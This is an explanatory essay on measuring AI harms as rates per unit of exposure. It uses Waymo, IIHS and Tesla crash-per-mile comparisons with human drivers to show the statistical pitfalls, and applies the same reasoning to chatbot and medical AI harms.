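# Crashes per mile and the missing exposure denominator for AI harms

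## What it takes to say that one way of working is safer than another

Road safety researchers measure how dangerous driving is by dividing crashes by miles driven. This adjusts for the amount of traffic, since a city with twice the traffic will usually have more crashes even if its drivers are no worse. Researchers now apply the same measure to driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the distance its cars have covered with nobody at the wheel (271.3 million miles through June 2026) and reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles. Its figure for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77. Critics can dispute the comparison in detail because the crashes and the miles are both on record.

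Nobody outside the AI companies has the complete records needed to do the same for a chatbot. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them, when American users come to them for support. They found no public source with complete figures on how many such conversations took place or how many went badly. Lawsuits and news stories describe individual deaths but don't provide these totals. Comparing chatbots with people would also require knowing how often a friend or a helpline volunteer gives a harmful answer in the same situation, and it isn't obvious which of the two is the right comparison.

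### Counts, exposure and rates

A count is the number of harmful events in some period. Exposure, in the definition that Mengesha and colleagues use, is "the opportunity for harm to occur": miles driven, conversations held, decisions made. Exposure goes under the line as the denominator, and the division gives a rate:

rate = count of harms ÷ exposure

A per-use rate measures exposure in uses of an AI system, where a use can be a conversation, a session or a decision.

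The mile is an obvious unit of exposure for cars, but AI systems often have no obvious unit. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists the candidates in medicine: every output a model generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is running in the background. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of them invisible to the staff. Suppose ten patients come to harm in a hospital whose system produced 100,000 outputs, informed 5,000 decisions and was active during 1,000 stays. The rate is 1 in 10,000 per output, 1 in 500 per decision and 1 in 100 per stay. All three rates are correct, but the vendor and the patients' lawyers would probably quote different ones.

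Leaving the denominator out altogether is worse. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving, but it did not order them to report the miles. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. What the regulator has is a count, and a reported count is the product of three things:

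reported count = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

A year with twice as many reported AI harms may be a year in which systems became twice as harmful per use, people used them twice as much, or journalists and victims became twice as likely to report what happened. These factors can also change in opposite directions. If use triples, the likelihood of reporting rises by half and harm per use falls by half, the count still more than doubles, and a newspaper could truthfully report a record year for harm from a system that had become much safer to use. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pieced together a rough estimate for their chatbot question from partial sources. They estimate that between 2024 and 2025 harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while conversations of the relevant kind rose about threefold, so harm per conversation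 fell by a little over 40 percent.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the count into the same factors in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The two papers share several contributors, and Santoro advised the project behind them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The point is arithmetic, though, so it hardly needs independent confirmation.

The last factor in the formula, under-reporting, is the share of real events that never reaches the record. It is the hardest factor to see because those events are missing from the data, and it may differ between humans and machines. This problem has long been familiar in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance warns companies against estimating how common a side effect is from reports that doctors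 and patients submit voluntarily.

### The human baseline

Even a good rate doesn't show by itself whether the number is high or low. *Measures of Risk*, a chapter in a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention textbook, gives the example of an outbreak in which several patients remember eating at the same restaurant. The restaurant may have made them ill, or it may simply be popular. To find out, investigators have to ask how many people would have eaten there anyway. Similarly, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will turn up in the histories of many people who come to harm, even if it played no part in the harm.

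The human baseline is the rate of the same harm when people do the same work under the same conditions. Dividing by it gives the rate ratio:

rate ratio = AI system's rate of harm ÷ human baseline

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer harms per unit of exposure. Waymo's injury figures give 0.67 ÷ 3.77, or about 0.18, which means 82 percent fewer crashes.

The chapter gives an example from Alaska, where health officials in 1998 investigated an apparent rise in cruise passengers visiting their ships' infirmaries with respiratory illness. They recorded 11.6 visits per 1,000 tourists per week, compared with 5.3 in the same months of 1997, a rate ratio of 2.2. Because both figures are per tourist, an increase in the number of tourists could not explain the rise. Laboratory samples showed mostly influenza A. The officials had a count, an exposure, and a comparison group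 that took the same kind of trip in the same months. It is rare to have all three for AI systems.

### How much of a difference is luck

Harmful events come irregularly, so the rate in any one stretch of driving or chatting will differ from the long-run rate by chance. Statisticians usually model this with the Poisson distribution. If the long-run average for some amount of exposure is λ events, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

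P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The formula assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a steady rate.

Suppose human drivers average four crashes over a certain distance, and a machine covers the same distance with two. The rate ratio is 0.5, but a machine exactly as dangerous as the humans would have two crashes or fewer about 24 percent of the time. If the distance were ten times longer, humans would average 40 crashes, and a machine with 20 would have the same ratio of 0.5. The chance that an equally dangerous machine would have 20 or fewer is below one in two thousand. The ratio's precision depends on the number of events, so more miles help only by adding events.

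When two groups are compared, the size of the smaller one largely determines how certain the conclusion can be. Waymo illustrates this with a school exam. If 3 in 10 pupils across a district fail, 10 failures in one class of 20 could be bad luck. Comparing the class with a state of 100,000 pupils instead of a district of 1,000 barely changes that. A few hundred million driverless miles can therefore support a firm conclusion about injuries, even though Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year.

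When the count k is zero, the formula reduces to e^(−λ), where λ is the true rate r multiplied by the exposure n. A clean record has a 5 percent chance when e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn ≈ 3. So after n units of exposure with no event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three." If a reviewer reads 1,000 chatbot conversations and finds no dangerous answer, dangerous answers are probably rarer than 3 in 1,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, there could still be up to 300,000 dangerous answers a week within that bound.

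The rule is hard to meet for rare harms. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, and so roughly 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

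The bound also depends on whether anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, lists two things to check when a study finds zero events: how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. A company that has received no complaints about its chatbot can report zero events, but it may have no n to use in the rule, because nobody examined most of the conversations.

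### Like with like

Recording more events reduces chance error, but not the error that comes from comparing two ways of working under different conditions. A large data set therefore only makes people more confident in the wrong answer when the conditions differ.

A human and a machine might each have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 per million in cities. The machine might drive 90 percent of its miles on highways, while the human drives 50 percent of theirs there.

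| | Highway miles | City miles | Overall crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Human | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 |

The rate ratio is 1.3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.52, so the machine looks 48 percent safer, even though it is no safer on either type of road. With the same mix of miles, a machine that had 1.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 6 in the city would have an overall rate of 1.95 and look 22 percent safer than the human, even though its crash rate would be 50 percent higher on both types of road.

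To correct the comparison, we can weight human crash rates by the machine's mix of roads. Weighted 90 to 10, the human rates average 1.3, and the ratio returns to 1. This requires separate counts of miles and crashes on each kind of road, for both the human and the machine. Tesla's published figures show why this matters. The company compared crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, but Goodall notes that before November 2022 drivers used this kind of automation almost exclusively on freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have since built separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets from police crash records and mileage data in four states.

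Other kinds of work also mix easy and hard cases, as driving does with highways and city streets. If a medical chatbot refers every complicated case to a doctor, its error rate falls and the doctor's rises, because the doctor now sees only the hard cases. The chatbot will then compare better with the doctor on error rate, even though neither has changed in skill.

### Harms that fit the formula badly

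Crashes are unusually well suited to a rate per mile because each one happens at a single moment, people notice it, and the car was undoubtedly in use at the time. Many of the harms that people attribute to AI are harder to measure this way.

Diffuse harm affects many people slightly, so no single case stands out. A petrol pump that delivers one percent less fuel than it displays cheats every customer, but none of them loses enough to make the local news. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms drawn mostly from news coverage, tend to miss this kind of harm. This is a problem with the count of harms, separate from the missing exposure denominator.

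Informational harm works through what people believe or decide. For example, a neighbour says confidently that a rash is nothing to worry about, and the listener cancels a doctor's appointment. Any damage comes from the cancelled appointment, which the listener might have cancelled anyway. Anyone counting such cases would have to decide how much of the outcome to attribute to the advice.

Some harms, such as those from smoking, appear long after the use that caused them. *Measures of Risk* reproduces figures from a study of British doctors between 1951 and 1961, in which current smokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 1.30 per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), compared with 0.07 for nonsmokers. Doctors who had quit at least 20 years earlier still died at a rate of 0.19, nearly three times the nonsmokers' rate, though that figure is very imprecise because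 it rests on two deaths. A researcher who counted lung cancers per cigarette only during each person's first year of smoking would have found tobacco almost harmless.

Correlated harm affects many users at once because they rely on the same system or share the same flaw. If a landlord fits every flat in a block with a lock that one master key opens, the block may go years without a burglary and then have many at once after somebody copies the key. The Poisson formula assumes independent events, so a long record without burglaries in that building is much weaker evidence of safety than 3/n implies.

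Researchers draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Mengesha and colleagues hold that analysts can use public data to build rough rates for some AI harms, with observable stand-ins for exposure (proxy denominators) where real usage is unknown. They consider these rates good enough to show whether harm per use is rising or falling. Abraham and colleagues also use proxy denominators, but found statistical models of this kind inadequate for determining risk. They would have expert panels use the results to judge what phase a harm has reached, such as rare or rapidly expanding. Others prefer to compare an AI system with people on the same cases, one task at a time, without calculating an overall figure for the system. A more sceptical view is that some harms cannot be measured per use, however complete the records become.

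## How crashes per mile are compared with human drivers, and what is disputed

Waymo's comparison requires crash and mileage counts for its own cars and for human drivers in the same places. Most of the disputes arise from the difficulty of making both crash rates cover the same kind of crash on the same kind of road.

### Which crashes count

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it files under the federal Standing General Order of 2021. A company must report a crash if its automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For the first four years, companies had to report almost any physical contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set a minimum level of property damage for reporting, close to the level at which human drivers must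 report a crash to the police.

People seldom report minor scrapes to the police, so including Waymo's would make its cars look much worse than they are compared with human drivers. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that both its own records and police records capture fairly well: those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag goes off, and those that seriously injure or kill someone. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to people in the Waymo, in another car or on foot. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car or its car was stopped in a legal parking space, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

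For the serious category, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If it cannot get the report before publication, it marks the case as unknown. The category contains so few crashes that one or two unknown cases could noticeably change the result.

Waymo's crash rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so a fair human rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Police across the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, which involved 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

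The mileage figures for Waymo come from its own logs. Waymo counts only miles with no human driver in the car, and publishes them by city and by small squares on the map.

### Turning police records into a human baseline

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and then makes two corrections.

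One allows for injury crashes that nobody reported. The federal regulator estimates that 32 percent of them never reach the police, so the records hold only 68 percent of the total, and Waymo scales the human figure up to match:

corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × police-reported rate

The human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes a correction for the estimated 32 percent of such crashes that go unreported. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 percent lower instead of 82 percent lower. The correction's weakness is that it relies on a national estimate, which researchers assembled from police data, insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo concedes that the true share may differ from city to city and that it has no simple way to put a margin of error on it. It makes no such correction for airbag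 or serious-injury crashes, because it has no estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes. People probably fail to report some of those crashes too, which would make the human rates in both categories slightly too low.

The other correction is for where the cars drive. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis follow passenger demand. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that during early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas where people crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate for their mix of areas rose to more than 30 percent above the county average. Waymo now weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there.

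Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day because the official traffic estimates are annual averages. This may well make its cars look worse relative to human drivers. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 41 percent of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. That could mean the robotaxis do more of their driving at night, but confirming it would require mileage by hour.

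### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo last updated its results on September 24, 2026, with data to the end of June. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars were in 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have been. The reduction was 82 percent both for crashes with any injury and for crashes in which an airbag went off. The previous update, published in June and covering 220 million miles, gave reductions of 94, 82 and 82 percent.

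The percentages for the serious category are based on only a few Waymo crashes. Waymo reports a reduction of 94.82 percent, or 55 fewer crashes than expected of human drivers. If E is the expected number, then 0.9482 × E = 55, so E is about 58 and Waymo had about 3. The city figures imply two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

Three crashes could easily have been one or six. The usual 95 percent interval starts at the long-run average that would produce 3 or more crashes only 2.5 percent of the time. It ends at the average that would produce 3 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. With the Poisson formula these work out as follows:

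- lower end: λ ≈ 0.62, and 0.62 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.01
- upper end: λ ≈ 8.77, and 8.77 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.15

The rate ratio is therefore somewhere between 0.01 and 0.15, which means between 85 and 99 percent fewer serious crashes.

This interval accounts only for chance and treats the human figure of 58 as exact, although that figure depends on every choice described above. Still, the human figure would have to be more than six times too high before the interval included "no difference". The exact percentage is less stable, since two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

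The injury crash figures are much firmer than they used to be because they now include about 183 crashes. An earlier version of the comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), had three injury crashes in 7.14 million miles, a rate of 0.41 per million miles.

### The insurers' institute does its own count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. To make the counts comparable, they removed from the robotaxi count the crashes that a person would not have reported, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human count.

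The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others. Many were repeats, because companies filed updates and sometimes two companies had to report the same crash. For example, General Motors, which owned Cruise, sent in its own copy of every Cruise report. Removing the repeats left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that took place off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

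The three researchers then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They classed only 159 incidents, or 22 percent, as certainly or possibly reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of which had nobody at the wheel.

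Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways. The rate ratio of 0.32, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40, gives the figure of 68 percent fewer crashes.

The crash rate depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which incidents a person would report. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved a driverless Waymo. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers felt sure a person would report would give 0.5, 88 percent below the human rate. Counting all 372 would be misleading, because it would compare every scrape with human records that omit about half of all crashes.

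Federal records provide some evidence that the researchers judged sensibly, mentioning police involvement in 68 percent of the incidents they rated reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of the rest. The researchers also counted all the doubtful incidents against Waymo.

The results vary a good deal by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
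|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | about 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's early data from Austin are too limited to show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had 2 crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The 95 percent interval around 2 crashes runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the result is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

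The modest result for San Francisco probably has more to do with the human baseline. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly within the city itself. Across that wider area, human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's human rate for San Francisco, weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 6.71, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. Even without that correction, the two human rates differ more than threefold. Waymo's weighting seems to match better where its cars drive, but the institute's figure is easier for an outsider to check.

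The institute's 68 percent and Waymo's 95 percent cover different crashes, so the lower figure does not correct the higher one. The 68 percent covers every crash that someone would report to the police, and 43 of the 64 Waymo crashes injured nobody. The 95 percent covers only crashes that seriously hurt or killed someone, over more than five times as many miles. Both analyses also report crashes with any injury, and there the institute found 81 percent fewer and Waymo 82 percent fewer. This agreement is slightly lucky, since the institute's rates were much lower than Waymo's for both Waymo cars (0.28 against 0.67) and human drivers (1.49 against 3.77).

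The reduction is probably larger for severe crashes because of the kinds of crash that robotaxis avoid. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light, but it has much less control over whether another driver hits it from behind. Teoh and colleagues likewise found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. The uncertainty interval for the 40 percent figure just includes no difference.

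### Miles that most companies keep to themselves

The federal order does not require companies to report miles driven, so they can choose whether to publish them. Waymo publishes its mileage, but the others publish little or none. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) calls mileage the "critical denominator", without which researchers cannot compare companies.

Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of its driverless cars, but without Cruise's mileage they could not say whether those cars crashed more often than Waymo's or than human drivers. In 29 percent of the Cruise crashes, one vehicle had struck the side of another, compared with 17 percent for Waymo. That higher share might only mean that Cruise had fewer crashes of other kinds.

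California is a partial exception because its Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to file quarterly data that include vehicle miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used these filings to calculate that Waymo had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. This is nine times the injury rate that Waymo publishes, because the commission counts any contact, however slight.

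Both sides want more mileage data. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, say that every developer should publish its mileage even if no government requires it. Teoh and colleagues want a legal requirement to report miles by month and place, with separate figures for cars that have a supervisor. They also warn that reading crash descriptions by hand cannot continue, because the number of incidents had grown by almost half by June 2025, six months after their data end.

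### Evidence from the company under test

Waymo writes the crash reports, counts the miles and calculates the headline figures itself. The reports often have passages blacked out. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an outside review of the company's crash descriptions, found no sign that Waymo was to blame in a group of 34 crashes, but acknowledged that it had mostly Waymo's side of the story.

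The worry is reasonable, because one robotaxi company, Cruise, has already withheld information. It had to sign a consent order with the federal regulator after it failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian.

Fault is the part of a crash record that a company can most easily slant. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, gives the example of a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect. Drivers behind keep running into it, and the law may fault them each time, yet the robotaxi could end up with twice as many crashes as a human. Koopman also objects to letting a company assign blame when it holds crash data that nobody else can see. These are strong arguments against any safety record that leaves out "blameless" crashes, but they do not apply to the figures of 68, 82 and 95 percent, which include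 all crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo mainly replies that others can check its work. It lists the federal report number of each crash it counts and offers its mileage and the data on human drivers for download. Hiding a crash that injured someone or set off an airbag would also break federal rules, and people outside the company would usually know about the crash. Teoh and colleagues assumed that no fatal crash had gone unreported, because the press would have noticed.

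Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence because they come from people outside Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. But Waymo supplied the mileage for that study, as it did for the institute's. Outsiders have therefore checked the crash counts to some extent, while the mileage still depends largely on the company's own reporting. A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion, because Waymo would have to have driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports for the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes to disappear.

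### Which human driver?

The human average in these comparisons includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. IIHS president David Harkey made this point in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release that announced the study. A critic can fairly ask whether doing better than that average is much of an achievement.

Which human drivers robotaxis should be compared with depends on the decision. A city that wants to know how robotaxis will affect its roads should compare them with all the drivers there now, including drunk ones. A sober person choosing between driving home and hailing a robotaxi wants to know how it compares with a sober driver. Teoh and colleagues call both questions legitimate and chose the average driver because the data were available.

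Calculating a crash rate for good drivers requires knowing how many miles they drive, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Goodall (2021) instead used studies that had filmed people in their own cars to estimate how much less risky driving was when the driver was "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious". Goodall then lowered the overall crash rate by that much to get the rate of a "model driver".

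The size of Waymo's lead limits how much this choice can matter. Model drivers would need an injury crash rate 82 percent below the average to match Waymo's cars, which some of them may achieve. To match the cars on serious injuries, they would need a rate 95 percent below the average.

Swiss Re tested a more modest version of the objection by comparing Waymo only with cars from recent model years, which have better safety equipment. The reduction in injury claims fell from 92 to 90 percent. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be another useful comparison, since they do the work that Waymo replaces, but Waymo says no public source has both their crashes and their miles.

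Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that any average will convince the public that these vehicles are safe. He expects people to judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. Federal investigators are examining a recent case in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A parent may not care that human drivers hit children more often per mile. Koopman is probably right about what the public will accept, but that does not change the crash rates.

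### Miles, trips and empty cars

Robotaxis drive many miles with nobody in them, on the way to a passenger or back to a depot, and this affects the comparison with human drivers. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no rider.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats and not from better driving, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved empty Waymos, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82 percent. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction.

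The other effect concerns trips. Passengers want to get somewhere, and miles driven to fetch them are a cost of the journey. Waymo covered 33.3 million miles in that quarter to provide 4.08 million rides, or about 8.2 miles of driving per ride, while the average ride was 4.25 miles long. Suppose each ride replaced a private car journey of the same length. The robotaxi would drive 1.92 miles for every mile the person would have driven, and the injury ratio would change accordingly:

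ratio per trip = ratio per mile × miles driven per passenger mile ≈ 0.18 × 1.92 ≈ 0.34

This means about 66 percent fewer injury crashes per trip, compared with 82 percent fewer per mile. The per-trip figure is a rough estimate because it combines injury rates from five metropolitan areas with one quarter's trips in California. It would be closer to 82 percent if the ride replaced a human taxi, which also drives empty between passengers.

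Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total traffic by over 80 percent before it caused more crashes overall. That calculation is not quite right, because the threshold depends on what the robotaxi trips replace. If they replace human driving, injury crashes would rise only if each human-driven mile became more than about 5.6 robotaxi miles. Any robotaxi mile that replaces walking or a train journey adds to the number of car crashes.

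Measuring exposure in hours would change the result again. If robotaxis averaged 80 percent of the speed of human drivers on the same streets, a robotaxi-to-human crash rate ratio of 0.18 per mile would become about 0.14 per hour. But Scanlon and colleagues know of nearly 20 studies of this kind from the past decade, and all of them use miles. Insurers also look for a measure of exposure that rises in proportion to expected losses and is inexpensive to obtain and verify, and miles meet both tests.

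### Deaths are still too few

Waymo publishes no separate death rate, because it says it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death is a useful test of that claim. It follows from the rule of three, with the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as r:

n ≈ 3 ÷ r = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles. In October the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said that it had passed 300 million, according to Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026). One company has now driven the distance that seemed so remote in 2016. But that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

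Scanlon and colleagues object that Kalra and Paddock count people killed, while fleets are measured by how many of their own vehicles were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death, but two drivers have been in a fatal crash. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below that.

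At the same rate, human drivers would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. Waymo's caution is therefore justified, because the evidence on deaths alone would meet the usual 95 percent standard only if its record contains at most one such crash. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of any driverless or supervised robotaxi in the federal data, but their data stop at the end of 2024.

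Waymo instead counts deaths together with serious injuries. This gives it more cases to compare, and is sensible provided that a serious robotaxi crash is no more likely to be fatal than a serious crash in a human-driven car. The company has also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations leave out new kinds of crash that the software might cause, including any from a fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

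Some people think the evidence is already strong enough to act on. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is clearly working. The comparison somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because patients in most such trials are assigned to treatment at random, whereas Waymo chooses its cities, and none of them gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results are therefore good evidence about similar driving but weaker evidence about very different conditions, such as a blizzard in Minnesota.

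### Tesla, where a human shares the driving

Tesla's safety reports resemble Waymo's, but they measure the crash rate of the software and a human driver together. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A software mistake leads to a crash only if the driver fails to correct it, and the driver can also make a mistake that causes one.

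Suppose the software makes 20 mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and an attentive driver catches 95 percent of them. Together they have 1 crash per million miles. If people driving alone have 2, the driver and software together crash half as often, even though the software by itself would crash ten times as often as a person. Better software can also make the combination less safe, because drivers may supervise it less carefully. The institute notes that watching a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

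The comparison group is also a problem. In one set of Tesla's figures, cars with Autopilot on had a crash rate 43 percent lower than cars that had only safety features such as automatic braking. After an adjustment for how much of the driving took place on freeways, the difference shrank to 10 percent, so most of it came from the type of road. Outsiders also can't easily compare the figures with those for the general public, because Tesla uses its own definition of a crash and releases little of the underlying data. The federal order doesn't solve this because, as Goodall pointed out, it collects data on Tesla's crashes but not on the miles driven.

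Tesla also reports its results as miles driven per crash, which makes improvements hard to compare. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but the same 250,000-mile increase from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

To estimate how the software would perform alone, it would help to know how often the human steps in. California's disengagement reports, in which companies list the occasions when a test car left automated mode, once seemed to provide this. But the number depends on how nervous the test drivers are, and a company can lower it by telling them to wait longer before taking over. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, the state required companies to file these reports while testing but not once they held a permit for commercial service. Teoh and colleagues handled interventions case by case. If a supervisor took the wheel to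 avoid an imminent crash and the car crashed anyway, they counted the automation as still driving, but their crash count could not include crashes that supervisors prevented.

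## The view that AI harms can be turned into rates from public data

Robotaxi companies know how far their cars have driven, but most won't publish the mileage, which is the main obstacle to calculating their crash rates. Some researchers think that for many other AI harms, too, someone has or could collect a count of how often people use the systems. Until those counts become public, analysts can estimate them from surveys, web traffic and company announcements.

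Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, named this gap the "denominator problem" in April 2026 and considers it the most important unsolved measurement challenge in AI governance. Hiring is his clearest example of a count that stays private. An estimated 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to handle job applications, and more than 90 percent of employers with such software rely on it to do the initial screening. Neither figure shows how many people the software rejected. Employers don't have to disclose when it screens a candidate, vendors don't report how many candidates it has screened, and no regulator keeps a total. But each rejection is probably in some employer's records, so a reporting rule could produce the denominator fairly quickly.

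### The choice of unit can change the trend

Even with better records, people in medicine would still have to agree on a unit, and the choice among Santoro's three candidates can determine whether a hospital seems to be getting safer. Suppose that in the invented hospital described earlier, the number of harmed patients rises from 10 to 12 the following year. Over the same period, the software's outputs double, the number of decisions clinicians make with its help stays the same, and patient encounters rise by a fifth.

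| Unit of exposure | First year | Second year | Rate, first year | Rate, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 100,000 | 200,000 | 10 per 100,000 | 6 per 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 per 1,000 | 2.4 per 1,000 |
| Patient encounter | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 |

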